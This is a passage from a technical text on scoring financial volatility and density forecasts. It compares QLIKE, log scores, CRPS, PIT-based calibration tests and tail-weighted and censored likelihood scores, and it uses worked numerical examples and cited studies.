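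Any unbiased proxy gives the same ranking in expectation, but the ranking takes more days to detect with a noisier proxy. Suppose the true variance is 1 every day, returns are normal, and one model forecasts 1 while another forecasts 1.2. The first model's expected lead in QLIKE is 0.0157 a day. With squared returns, the daily difference has a standard deviation of 0.236, so the lead takes about 900 days to reach two standard errors. With realized variance from 78 five-minute returns, and volatility constant within the day, the standard deviation falls to 0.027 and 12 days are enough. The gain from using realized variance is smaller in real markets because volatility changes during the day and very short returns contain trading noise. But fat tails make squared returns even noisier, and with Student-t returns and ν at 8, the 900 days become nearly 1,600.

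Patton compared two simple forecasts of IBM's variance over 2,500 days: the average squared return over the previous 60 days, and RiskMetrics, which gives past squared returns exponentially declining weights. RiskMetrics had the lower QLIKE with every proxy. The difference was significant at the 5% level with three versions of realized variance, but only at the 10% level with squared returns.

Under squared error, however, the 60-day average did slightly better, though not significantly. Squared error and QLIKE weight days differently. A variance forecast that is 10% too high has a squared error of 0.01 when the true variance is 1 and 2.56 when it is 16, while its expected QLIKE loss is the same on both days. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, show that two losses with Patton's property can even produce completely contradictory rankings.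 A researcher who wants to report a variance loss beside the log score therefore has a reason to choose QLIKE, which penalizes variance errors the same way as the normal log score.

Realized variance must also cover the same hours as the forecast. If the trading session accounts for three quarters of the day's variance, using the session's realized variance without adjustment will favour models that forecast 25% too low. Hansen and Lunde multiplied IBM's realized variance by 4.49 to make its average equal to that of the squared daily returns. The length of the trading day alone would have suggested a factor of 3.7. They calculated their factor from the whole evaluation period, which is harmless because the factor is used only to evaluate the forecasts, not to make them.

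*Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) criticizes QLIKE for favouring forecasts with an upward bias. A correct forecast still has the lowest expected loss, but raising a noisy forecast can reduce its expected loss. If a forecaster's errors in the log variance are independent of the true variance and normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, multiplying every forecast by 1.046 gives the lowest expected QLIKE. The normal log score favours the same upward bias.

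The asymmetry can affect comparisons of real models. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests neural networks pretrained on large collections of time series against Log-HAR, a regression of log realized variance on its recent averages. At horizons longer than one day, the networks whose variance forecasts were lower on average than Log-HAR's also had a higher QLIKE. Part of that gap in QLIKE may reflect the direction of their errors as well as their size.

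### When the models have different shapes

In most comparisons of density forecasts, each model has its own innovation distribution. Zhao and colleagues, for example, use the density fitted in each window, so their scores reflect both the variance forecast and the shape of the distribution.

A model with worse variance forecasts can then score higher. Suppose the innovations follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 8. Model A forecasts the variance exactly but assumes normal innovations. Model B assumes the right shape but forecasts a variance 20% too low every day.

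| | A: right variance, normal shape | B: variance 20% too low, right shape |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per day, each model's own density | 0.0153 | 0.0094 |
| Loss per day from the variance error, normal density for both | 0 | 0.0134 |

B's predictive log-likelihood would be about 9 points higher than A's over 1,600 days, even though A's variance forecasts are perfect. B would score lower than A only if its variance forecasts were more than about 25% too low or 35% too high. B's fat tails match the returns better and also reduce the penalty for its low variance, because a Student-t density assigns more probability to large returns.

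Improving the variance forecast can affect the log score much less than using the wrong distribution does. In Hansen and Lunde's comparison on the Deutschmark, the best of 330 models had a QLIKE only 0.0028 lower than GARCH(1,1). That would improve the log score by about 0.0014 a day, a tenth of what a normal forecast loses when the innovations are Student-t with ν = 8.

### Why a Student-t score can favour the wrong variance

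Scoring all the variance forecasts under the same fat-tailed density may not give the true variance the highest expected score if that density has the wrong shape.

To see why, consider the volatility σ that gives the highest expected score. Setting the derivative with respect to ln σ to zero gives, for a normal density,

E[z²] = 1,

and for a Student-t density,

E[(ν + 1)z² / (ν − 2 + z²)] = 1.

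In both conditions, z is the return minus its mean, divided by the forecast volatility. The normal condition holds when the forecast variance equals the true variance, whatever the shape of the distribution. In the Student-t condition, a single return contributes at most ν + 1, so the forecast variance that satisfies it depends on how much of the true variance comes from extreme days.

Qi, Xiu and Fan (2010), in *Non-Gaussian Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of GARCH Models*, calculated the solution for many pairs of distributions. Here are some of their results, with the square added to show the effect on the variance:

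| Density used for scoring | True innovations | Best volatility forecast, relative to the truth | Best variance forecast, relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t, ν = 4 | Normal | 1.174 | 1.38 |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | Normal | 1.107 | 1.23 |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | Student-t, ν = 5 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | Student-t, ν = 4 | 0.953 | 0.91 |
| Student-t, ν = 11 | Student-t, ν = 4 | 0.916 | 0.84 |

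If the scoring density has fatter tails than the innovations, forecasts that are too high usually score better than correct ones. For example, a Student-t density with ν = 5 has a taller, narrower centre than a normal density with the same variance, so widening it improves its fit to normal innovations. In this case, a forecast that overstates volatility by 10.7% scores about 0.007 a day more than a correct one, or 11 points over 1,600 days. When the innovations have fatter tails than the scoring density, forecasts that are too low usually score better.

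The same problem affects estimation, where the wrong Student-t likelihood biases the parameters of a GARCH model. If the innovations are normal and ν is fixed at 5, the estimate of a true α of 0.08 would tend towards 0.098 in a large sample. The estimate of ω would rise in the same proportion, while that of β would be unaffected. The density forecasts may score well for a Student-t with ν = 5, but their variance is 23% too high. The average of z² over the evaluation days would reveal this, because it would be about 0.82 instead of 1.

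Estimating ν along with the other parameters usually reduces the bias but, as Qi and colleagues point out, removes it only if the true distribution belongs to the chosen family. A symmetric Student-t with any ν is still wrong if the innovations are skewed. To correct the bias, Qi and colleagues first fit the model with a normal likelihood and use its residuals to estimate the correction factor. They then refit the model with the fat-tailed likelihood, including that factor.

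They do this because the normal likelihood has a drawback too. It gives extreme returns so much influence that the estimates become noisy. If the innovations are Student-t with ν = 5, their formulas imply that normal-likelihood estimates have 2.5 times the sampling variance of estimates made with the correct likelihood. A more accurate distribution shape can therefore improve the variance forecasts by making the parameter estimates more precise. Hansen and Lunde found something similar when they judged models only on variance. EGARCH did far better when they fitted it with Student-t errors.

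### Eighty models on two indices

Bao and colleagues combine each of ten innovation distributions with each of eight variance equations, so their 80 models show how much each part contributes. Five of the distributions are symmetric and five allow skewness. The returns start in January 1990, and the forecasts cover the last 1,700 days.

The table gives mean log scores for five distributions and two variance equations, with the paper's signs reversed. APARCH lets falls and rises affect volatility differently, and the power of volatility it models is estimated from the data. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and fatter tails than the normal.

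| Innovation distribution | S&P 500, GARCH | S&P 500, APARCH | NASDAQ, GARCH | NASDAQ, APARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.6437 | −1.6135 | −2.0298 | −2.0191 |
| Student-t | −1.6288 | −1.6067 | −2.0220 | −2.0140 |
| Skewed Student-t | −1.6280 | −1.6061 | −2.0190 | −2.0094 |
| Mixture of two normals | −1.6303 | −1.6030 | −2.0246 | −2.0087 |
| Laplace | −1.6564 | −1.6405 | −2.0641 | −2.0554 |

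The best model on the S&P 500, APARCH with the mixture distribution, scored 0.0407 a day higher than GARCH with normal innovations. Changing the variance equation first gains 0.0302, and then changing the distribution gains another 0.0105. In the opposite order, the distribution gains 0.0134 and the variance equation 0.0273. The variance equation accounts for between 67% and 74% of the lead. On the NASDAQ, making both changes gains 0.0211, and the variance equation's share is between 51% and 75%, depending on the order. The gains from making each change alone don't add up to the total because all the parameters are re-estimated together.

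Two of the NASDAQ scores show why a total is hard to interpret on its own. GARCH with skewed Student-t innovations, which has the better distribution shape, scored −2.0190, and APARCH with normal innovations, which has the better variance equation, scored −2.0191. Their totals over 1,700 days differ by less than a fifth of a point.

Fatter tails do not always raise the score. The Laplace distribution has fatter tails than the normal, but it scored lower with both variance equations on both indices. On the S&P 500, APARCH with Laplace innovations still scored higher than GARCH with normal innovations.

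Bao and colleagues conclude that a good model needs skewness in the distribution, and asymmetry and long memory in the variance. Long memory means that the effect of a shock on volatility fades more slowly than in GARCH. Their scores support asymmetry most strongly. The gain from skewness depends on the model. With GARCH on the S&P 500, replacing the normal with a Student-t adds 0.0149 to the score, while replacing the Student-t with its skewed version adds only 0.0008. On the NASDAQ, the skewed version adds 0.0030.

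The evidence for long memory is weaker. With normal innovations, adding it to APARCH lowered the score by 0.0005 on the S&P 500 and raised it by 0.0007 on the NASDAQ. A model that splits the variance into a lasting and a temporary component beat GARCH by 0.0040 and 0.0076 respectively, a smaller gain than APARCH's.

The best model's lead over GARCH with normal innovations was significant on the S&P 500 (p = 0.007) after using White's reality check to adjust for the search over 79 competitors. On the NASDAQ, the p-value was 0.145, or 0.097 with a less conservative version of the test.

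The skewed Student-t's place near the top of the log scores is less certain than the mixture's, because it seems likely that one of the calculations for it contains a mistake. Bao and colleagues also estimated each model's divergence from the truth using the forecast probability of a return no higher than the one observed. In theory, differences between models should be about the same under this method as under the log score. For GARCH on the S&P 500, the Student-t beat the normal by 0.0149 in log score and by 0.0173 on the other measure. The skewed Student-t beat the normal by 0.0157 in log score but was worse than the normal by 0.0304 on the other measure.

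### Separating volatility from shape

Bao and colleagues' grid also works on a small scale. If a new model changes both the variance equation and the distribution, a researcher needs only two more models to compare it properly with a benchmark: the new equation with the old distribution, and the old equation with the new distribution. Without them, readers cannot tell whether a complicated volatility model beat GARCH with normal innovations mainly because it used a Student-t distribution.

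Even a full grid does not separate the two effects completely, because changing the distribution also changes the estimated variance parameters. To compare the variance forecasts alone, the researcher can score every model's saved forecasts under a normal density, using the variance of each model's whole forecast density. This requires no refitting. Returns need not be normal, since the aim is to rank the variances rather than find the best density.

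To compare shapes, the researcher takes the mean and volatility forecasts from one model, computes the standardized returns z_t, and fits each distribution to those in the estimation window. The ln σ_t terms then cancel on each evaluation day, so the score difference between distributions A and B is ln p_A(z_t) − ln p_B(z_t). If the shared variance forecasts are poor, the best-fitting shape may partly compensate for them. Mixing days of high and low volatility produces fat tails even when the innovations are normal, so if the model misses changes in volatility, the innovations will seem to have fatter tails than they do.

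QLIKE with a realized measure checks the variance forecasts more precisely than normal scoring with squared returns, and a researcher can report it beside the log score of each model's own density. *Improving volatility forecasts of the Nikkei 225 stock index* does this for realized versions of EGARCH. A model that used several realized measures together did best on both criteria, so its lead in log score probably reflects better volatility forecasts and not just a better-fitting shape. If a model leads in log score but not in QLIKE, the shape of its distribution is the likelier explanation, provided the QLIKE comparison has enough days to detect a difference in the variance forecasts. The QLIKE ranking can depend on the proxy, as it did for twelve equity indices in *Proper-Score Observation-Driven Filters* (2026), so the researcher should choose the proxy before seeing the results.

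## Extreme days and near misses

A single crash can outweigh two years of ordinary days in a predictive log-likelihood. Suppose two models both forecast a mean of zero and a volatility of 1%, one with normal innovations and the other with Student-t innovations (ν = 8). If the return is −5%, the normal forecast scores −0.919 − 12.5 = −13.42. The Student-t forecast scores −0.806 − 4.5 ln(1 + 25/6) = −8.20, which is 5.2 points better. If the return is 1.5%, the normal forecast scores −2.04, about 0.2 higher than the Student-t forecast's −2.24.

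At that rate, the normal forecast needs 27 days with returns of exactly 1.5% to make up for the crash. Real samples also contain quiet days, on which the Student-t forecast scores higher. Even if every return except the crash came from a normal distribution, the normal forecast would gain only about 0.009 a day on average and would need about 560 trading days to catch up.

The gap between the two scores widens quickly as the fall gets larger, because the normal score drops with the square of the return and the Student-t score only with its logarithm. At a return of −10%, the normal forecast scores −50.9 and the Student-t forecast scores −13.7.

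### Infinite scores

A forecast that gives the observed return a density of zero scores ln 0, which is minus infinity, and the total stays there however well the forecast does on later days. This can happen to any forecast that covers only a limited range of returns. A histogram of past returns, for example, gives zero density to any return below the lowest in the window.

Software can also produce an infinite score by mistake. Suppose a central bank holds its currency almost fixed, a normal model forecasts a volatility of 0.1%, and the currency then falls by 5%. The correct log score is about −1,249. A program that computes the density before taking its log will round the density to zero and return minus infinity. Computing the log density directly from the formula avoids this.

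### When a few days decide the ranking

Critics of the log score object that a few days can decide a comparison. In the example, if the innovations are Student-t with ν at 8, the Student-t forecast has an expected lead of 0.0153 a day. Almost all of that lead comes from returns more than three volatilities from zero, which occur on 0.85% of days, or about two a year.

The same thing happens with real data. Ataei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Two Faces of Financial Chaos*, forecast a monthly index of how much US stocks' returns differ from one another. Their regime-switching model beat a Gaussian benchmark, but a simple fat-tailed benchmark achieved three quarters of the same gain, all of it from March 2020. Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, report a gain even more concentrated in one period, for forecasts of quarterly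 US output. Their model's cumulative gain in log score over a restricted version was 9.8 in the inflationary period of the 1970s and 1980s, and 1,108.2 in the Covid-19 period, or 221.6 a quarter. A normal forecast would have to miss by about 21 standard deviations to lose that much in one quarter. The root mean squared errors of the two models' point forecasts were within 2% of each other at every horizon.

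A crisis can widen or narrow the Student-t model's lead over the normal model in daily log score. In Zhao and colleagues' forecasts for the S&P 500, the Student-t model led by 0.0228 a day between January 2020 and May 2026, and by 0.0789 a day during the crisis in the first six months. Those months contain about 8% of the days but account for about 27% of the total lead. On the FTSE, however, the lead was slightly smaller in the crisis (0.0437) than over the whole period (0.0476), and on the Nikkei the normal model scored 0.0109 a day higher during the crisis. The log score depends on the return relative to the forecast volatility, so a 5% fall lowers the score much less once volatility forecasts have risen. An isolated fall in a calm market can lower it more than a month of turmoil. The Student-t model also raises its volatility forecast less after a large shock, which may have lowered its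 score on the Nikkei when the turmoil lasted.

Outliers affect the ranking of volatility forecasts as well as that of distribution shapes. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, warn that the log score's sensitivity to outliers can favour models with larger variances, even when these are worse for most observations. If one normal forecast has the correct volatility of 1% and another has 1.1%, the second scores 2.07 higher on a day with a return of −5%. Its expected loss relative to the correct forecast on an ordinary day is 0.0085, so one −5% day offsets about 240 ordinary days of overstated volatility.

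### The case for the penalty

Defenders of the log score reply that the normal forecast's loss is justified. That forecast gave a fall of 5% or more a probability of about one in 3.5 million, or once in 14,000 years of trading. The Student-t forecast gave it one in 4,800, or once in 19 years. Such a fall is strong evidence against the normal forecast, and a bank that had relied on that forecast would have held too little capital.

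*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. An example from *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows what other scores can miss. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.001. Under the Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability, forecasts of 0 and 0.002 have the same expected loss. Under the log score, forecasting 0.002 instead of the true probability adds about 0.0003 to the expected loss, while forecasting 0 makes it infinite. Someone selling insurance against the event would also prefer the forecast of 0.002.

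This reply justifies the size of the penalty but doesn't make the ranking reliable. A sample of 1,600 days would contain only about 14 returns beyond three volatilities, and those returns provide almost all of the sample's information about these two shapes.

The other complaint is that the score is local. Catania and Nonejad cite outliers and the lack of credit for near misses as reasons for evaluating their daily density forecasts with a version of CRPS instead. *Extropy* (2011) objects more broadly that the score ignores the probabilities of all outcomes that did not occur. It proposes adding the logarithm of one minus the forecast probability for each of these outcomes, and mentions the financial crisis as a reason to evaluate the probabilities of extreme events even when they don't occur.

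Defenders of the predictive log-likelihood reply that only the return that occurred is evidence about the forecast, and that putting probability on returns that never occur lowers the score anyway. A forecaster who puts 1% of the probability there loses about 0.01 of log-likelihood each day. Near misses are also rare with daily returns, because most volatility models forecast a density with a single peak near zero. A forecast that puts a lot of probability close to the return therefore usually has a high density at the return too.

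### The continuous ranked probability score

CRPS compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. If F(x) is the forecast probability of a return no higher than x, and r is the observed return, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ r})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ r} is a step from zero to one at the outcome. Lower values are better. Waghmare and Ziegel give an equivalent form,

CRPS = E|X − r| − ½ E|X − X′|,

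where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the forecast's average distance from the outcome, and the second makes an allowance for the forecast's own spread. CRPS has the same units as the return, and for a forecast of a single value it is the absolute error. It needs no density, so a researcher can compute it directly from simulated returns.

For a normal forecast, with z = (r − μ)/σ, the formula is

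CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. Far from the mean, this is close to |r − μ| − 0.564σ, so each further percentage point of loss adds one point. The table applies both scores to the two forecasts from the start of the section:

| Return | Log score, normal | Log score, Student-t | CRPS, normal | CRPS, Student-t |
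|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.92 | −0.81 | 0.234 | 0.215 |
| 1.5% | −2.04 | −2.24 | 0.994 | 1.018 |
| −5% | −13.42 | −8.20 | 4.436 | 4.449 |
| −10% | −50.92 | −13.73 | 9.436 | 9.449 |

A correct normal forecast with a volatility of 1% has an average CRPS of 0.564, so a −5% day adds as much to the total CRPS as about eight average days. Bolin and Wallin point out that the log score is not always more sensitive than CRPS. For a Laplace forecast, both scores change linearly with the size of the return. For a Student-t forecast, the log score changes more slowly than CRPS for large enough returns.

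CRPS also rewards near misses. Suppose the return is 2%, forecast A spreads its probability evenly between 1% and 1.9%, and forecast B spreads its probability evenly between −1.9% and −1%. Both have a log score of minus infinity, but A has the better CRPS, 0.40 compared with 3.30, because its range is closer to the return.

### What CRPS gives up

On the −5% day in the table, the normal forecast has the better CRPS, although it gave the crash almost no probability. Both forecasts are on average about five points from the outcome, so the first term is nearly the same. The difference comes from the second term, which is 0.564 for the normal and 0.551 for the Student-t, because Student-t draws are typically a little closer together. The Student-t forecast does better only when the return is within about 0.72 volatilities of the mean.

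CRPS is proper, so it still favours the Student-t on average if that is the true distribution. The expected lead is 0.0007 a day and comes entirely from the taller centre of the density. This lead would take roughly 1,700 days to reach two standard errors, compared with about 1,450 for the log score. CRPS is therefore not much worse at telling these two shapes apart, but it uses almost no information from the tail. If two forecasts differed only in the probability of a crash, CRPS would barely separate them. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes more generally that CRPS can seem lenient towards forecasts that gave the outcome no probability.

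Another drawback is that CRPS gives more weight to volatile periods. Forecasting double the true variance raises the expected CRPS by 0.020 a day when volatility is 1% and by 0.080 when it is 4%, while the expected loss in log score is the same in both cases. A model that forecasts well in crises can therefore have a better average CRPS than its rivals even if it is worse in calm years. Some users may want that, since errors in a crisis cost more money.

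Bolin and Wallin measured the effect in a simulated stochastic volatility model. They generated 500 series of 600 observations and checked how often each score ranked the correct model above models with too high or too low a volatility. CRPS did so considerably less often than the log score. But volatility varies far more in their simulation than in a stock index, with a rise of one standard deviation in log volatility multiplying volatility by about five, so the disadvantage of CRPS should be smaller for index returns.

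Their remedy is a scaled CRPS, which divides the forecast's average distance from the outcome by E|X − X′| and adds half the logarithm of E|X − X′|. Lower values are better. The score is proper and can be computed from simulated returns alone, and in the simulation it was almost indistinguishable from the log score. But it still grows linearly with the return, and on the −5% day it also gives the normal forecast the better score.

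### Where the rankings differ

*Estimating real-world probabilities* (Crisóstomo, 2020) derives density forecasts of asset prices from option prices between 1994 and 2017 and corrects them for investor sentiment. The correction improved both the log score and the CRPS for all 15 combinations of model and risk preference. It adjusts the mean and volatility as well as the tails, so it is not surprising that the two measures agree.

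The log score and CRPS are more likely to disagree when one model's forecasts are too wide and the other's are too narrow. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that CRPS favors the narrower forecast for a distribution of any shape, as it did for the normal distributions earlier, provided the forecast has the right shape. The log score usually favors the wider one. In forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and in a retail sales competition, the teams with the flattest forecasts generally ranked at least as high by log score as by CRPS, and those with the sharpest forecasts ranked at least as high by CRPS as by log score. A volatility model that tends to forecast too high should therefore look better by log score than by CRPS.

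CRPS may also leave more models tied. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* uses it to compare simulated returns with actual returns on SPY. The hidden Markov model tied or beat every benchmark, but only independent normal draws were significantly worse than it. This is weak evidence about CRPS, because the simulations were not updated each day and so did not test next-day volatility forecasts.

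CRPS belongs to a family of scores that raise the distances |X − r| and |X − X′| to a power β, with β = 1 for CRPS. A higher β makes large errors count for more. In a constructed example from *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the best-scoring model changes when β passes about one.

### Trimming and flooring

Some researchers limit the influence of extreme days by changing the data or the score. Deleting every return beyond three volatilities would remove nearly all of the Student-t's expected lead in the earlier example. It would also reward a forecaster for giving those returns no probability. *Information-Theoretic Model for the Growth Optimal Portfolio of Stocks* (2026) rejects deleting extreme returns because they matter so much in risk management. With all returns included, fat-tailed densities with three to four degrees of freedom best described its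 stock portfolios.

Winsorizing, which replaces extreme returns with a cut-off value, is milder but has the same bias. Wang and Rachev (2025), in *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting*, winsorize stock returns at the 1% level when cleaning their data, and they evaluate forecasts with both the log score and CRPS. Their model is designed to capture sudden jumps, so if the evaluation returns were cleaned the same way, the comparison leaves out much of the behavior the model is meant to forecast. Winsorizing also creates repeated returns at exactly the cut-off, which a forecaster could exploit by putting a narrow spike in the predictive density there.

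Flooring replaces any score below a limit with the limit and leaves the returns unchanged. Organizers of the FluSight influenza forecasting challenge used a limit of −10, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that the score is then no longer proper. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, gives an example of this problem with probabilities floored at 0.001. If an event's true probability is 0.0005, a forecaster who states zero gets the same score as one who states the true probability when the event happens, and a slightly higher score when it doesn't.

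With daily returns, a floor at −10 gives forecasters only a tiny incentive to cheat. If the true distribution is the Student-t with ν = 8, a forecaster who moves all the probability from beyond the floor into the centre raises the expected score by about 0.0001 a day. The floor affects rankings much more. On the −5% day, it shrinks the Student-t's lead from 5.2 to 1.8, and on the −10% day it removes the lead because both forecasts score −10. The floor also depends on units, because −10 with returns in decimals corresponds to −14.6 with returns in percent.

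Until the 2018/2019 season, FluSight also tried to reward near misses within the log score by adding up the probabilities of the observed outcome and its neighbours before taking the logarithm. This score is improper too, because the adding spreads out the forecast, so forecasters gain by stating a narrower one than they believe. If returns were normal with a volatility of 1% and the score counted all probability within 0.5 percentage points of the return, the best volatility to state would be about 0.96%.

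Bolin and Wallin limit the influence of outliers by capping the distances in CRPS at a constant c, which bounds the score and keeps it proper. But a fixed cap gives less weight to days when volatility is high, and it can't be scaled by the true volatility, which is unknown. The cap also discards some of the little information CRPS has about the tail.

For the log score, it is better to change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 99% weight to the normal density with a volatility of 1% and 1% weight to one with a volatility of 5%. The score on the −5% day rises from −13.42 to −7.63, and the score on any other day falls by at most about 0.01. The mixture's variance is 24% higher, so a forecaster who wants to keep the original variance has to narrow the main density. The score stays proper, and the forecaster has to say in advance how likely a crash is.

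## Calibration, tails and risk measures

The predictive log-likelihood ranks models, but the highest-scoring model may still be poor. Bao and colleagues, for example, rejected the hypothesis that the forecast distribution was the true one, even for their best-scoring models. To judge a single model, researchers check its calibration, meaning whether returns fall in each part of the forecast distribution as often as the model predicts.

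### The probability integral transform

The usual tool is the probability integral transform, or PIT, the forecast probability of a return no higher than the one observed:

u_t = ∫_{−∞}^{r_t} f_t(x) dx.

Under a normal forecast with mean zero and a volatility of 1%, a return of −1% has a PIT of 0.16 and a return of 2% has a PIT of 0.98. If every day's forecast is correct, returns fall below the forecast's 10% quantile on 10% of days, below its 20% quantile on 20% of days, and so on. The PITs are then uniform between zero and one and, for one-day forecasts, independent.

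A histogram of the PITs should therefore be flat. The table shows the left end of this histogram when a normal forecast is wrong. Returns are normal in the first three rows and follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 8 in the last.

| Normal forecast | Returns in the lowest tenth of the forecast | Returns in the lowest hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 1% |
| Volatility 20% too low | 15.3% | 3.1% |
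| Volatility 25% too high | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| Right volatility, tails too thin | 8.9% | 1.4% |

A volatility forecast that is too low makes the histogram U-shaped, and one that is too high puts a hump in the middle. A wrong mean tilts it, and skewed returns make one end fuller than the other.

Forecast tails that are too thin are harder to see in a histogram. With ten bars, both end bars would be slightly low, as if the forecast were too wide, because the excess returns are confined to the outermost 1% or 2% of the forecast distribution. Over 1,600 days, a correct forecast puts about 160 returns in each bar, with a standard error of 12. The thin-tailed forecast would put about 142 in each end bar, only 1.5 standard errors below 160.

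The histogram ignores the order of the days, so it can't show whether a model has the dynamics right. A model that forecasts the same long-run distribution every day may produce a nearly flat histogram, but its PITs close to zero and one will cluster in turbulent months. This clustering shows up as autocorrelation in (u_t − ½)². Autocorrelation in u_t itself suggests that the model has missed a predictable mean.

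However, a well-calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulate outcomes from a normal distribution with variance 2/3, whose mean is drawn each time from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/3. One forecaster knows the current mean, and another always forecasts the overall distribution, a standard normal. Both have uniform PITs, so the PIT can't be used to choose between them, though it can expose a bad model. The log score favours the first forecaster, with a mean of −1.22 against −1.42 for the second (the paper's sign is reversed here, so higher is better).

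### Berkowitz's test

Jeremy Berkowitz proposed in 2001 to turn the PITs into values that should be standard normal:

x_t = Φ⁻¹(u_t),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a normal forecast, x_t is simply the standardized return z_t. The researcher then fits the regression

x_t = c + ρx_{t−1} + sη_t,

with η_t standard normal. If the forecasts are correct, c and ρ are zero and s is one. The test statistic is twice the amount by which the fitted values raise the log-likelihood of the x_t above its level at c = 0, ρ = 0 and s = 1. With three free parameters, it should exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time under correct forecasts.

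If a model's volatility forecasts were 10% too low every day but the model were otherwise correct, the statistic would average about 41 over 1,600 days but only about 9 over 250. A test on a year of data would therefore detect the error only about half the time.

A major weakness of the test is that it checks only the mean, variance and autocorrelation of x_t. If returns are Student-t and the forecast is normal with the right variance, x_t still has a mean of zero, a variance of one and no autocorrelation, so the test can't detect that the forecast has the wrong shape. Bao and colleagues therefore call the normal assumption for η_t restrictive and replace it with a flexible density. A regression on x_{t−1} also misses volatility clustering, which shows up in the squares of x_t.

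The same transform makes it possible to estimate a model's divergence from the unknown truth. Changing variables from r to x multiplies the true density and the forecast density by the same factor, so their ratio is unchanged:

ln p(r_t) − ln f(r_t) = ln q(x_t) − ln φ(x_t).

Here q is the true density of x_t and φ is the standard normal density. The researcher can estimate q from the x_t and average the right-hand side, but each model needs its own estimate of q, which has its own sampling error. When two models are compared, p cancels and q is not needed, so Bao and colleagues recommend the PIT for judging one model's adequacy and the log score for comparing models.

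The two methods can give different impressions of the same model. Amisano and Geweke (2008), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of assets returns*, the working paper behind their 2010 article, applied both to five models of the S&P 500 and concluded that each revealed strengths and weaknesses that the other did not. For example, the mixture model from Geweke and Amisano's 2007 paper beat its competitors on S&P 500 returns, but checks of its predictive distributions, both in and out of sample, still showed deficiencies and suggested improvements.

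### Weighting the left tail

A bank's risk managers care mostly about large losses, and a model can earn a high log score on ordinary days while describing losses badly. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game. A vase holds one silver, two orange and three blue balls, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes the numbers are one, four and one, while his friend Pam believes they are two, one and three. Pam's forecast has the better expected log score, by 0.20, mainly because she is right about the blue balls. But Jim has the right probability of winning the car, and Pam's is double the true value.

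An obvious remedy is to multiply each day's log score by a weight:

w(r_t) ln f_t(r_t).

Amisano and Giacomini proposed this weighting in 2007. To focus on losses, the researcher can set the weight w to one for returns below a threshold and to zero for all others.

The weighted score is improper, meaning that a forecaster can raise the expected score by reporting a density other than the true one. Suppose returns are normal with a volatility of 1% and only days with returns below −2%, about 2.3% of all days, count towards the score. A forecaster who doubles the density everywhere below −2% and scales down the rest gains ln 2, or 0.69, on each of those days and loses nothing on the others, which have zero weight. Over 1,600 days, about 36 days count and the gain is about 25 points. The best strategy is to forecast a fall of more than 2% with certainty every day, which gains about 138 points.

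This follows from the propriety of the ordinary log score. If W is the average weight under the true density p, then

E[w(r) ln f(r)] = W ∫ [w(r)p(r)/W] ln f(r) dr.

The expression in square brackets is a density, so the right-hand side is an ordinary expected log score for returns that follow that density. The best forecast is therefore w(r)p(r)/W instead of p(r).

The bias also affects forecasters who aren't trying to game the score. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, compare a standard normal density with a Student-t density that has five degrees of freedom and the same variance. Below about −2.5, the Student-t density is higher. If the threshold is lower than that, the Student-t scores higher on every day included in the comparison, even when the returns really are normal.

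### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only by how well they predicted disasters is an informal version of the same mistake, because dropping the other days ranks forecasts exactly as giving them zero weight does. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, for example, the press paid great attention to economists who had predicted it. Lerch and colleagues call the result the forecaster's dilemma, in which always predicting a catastrophe is a good strategy because only catastrophes count.

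Their simulation adds an "extremist" to the two forecasters above. The extremist knows the current mean but always adds 2.5 to it. The table gives mean log scores over 10,000 outcomes, again with the sign reversed.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the mean | −1.22 | −2.30 |
| States the overall distribution | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 |

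The extremist ranks last by a wide margin on the full sample but first on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, but the true mean then averages only 0.7, because most of an extreme outcome is luck. The correct forecast therefore falls short by 1.4 on average, while the extremist's overshoots by 1.1. The correct forecast wins even on extreme outcomes when outcomes are highly predictable, but the size of a single day's fall is mostly luck, so the dilemma arises there.

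Researchers can safely compare models on a subset of days if they select those days using only information known at the forecast origin, such as the forecast itself or the previous day's realized variance. Selecting days by their outcome, such as a 3% market fall, is not safe. Choosing a crisis period in hindsight, such as the first half of 2020, is a milder form of the same problem, because the period contains many ordinary days but the researcher still picked it for what happened in it.

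### The censored likelihood score

Diks and colleagues' solution is to discard detail outside the tail without discarding the days. Suppose the researcher records the exact return if it is at or below a threshold c, and otherwise records only "above c". Statisticians call such data censored. A density forecast f with distribution function F gives the recorded outcome a density of f(r) in the first case and a probability of 1 − F(c) in the second. The log score for the censored outcome is therefore

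ln f(r) if r ≤ c, and ln(1 − F(c)) if r > c.

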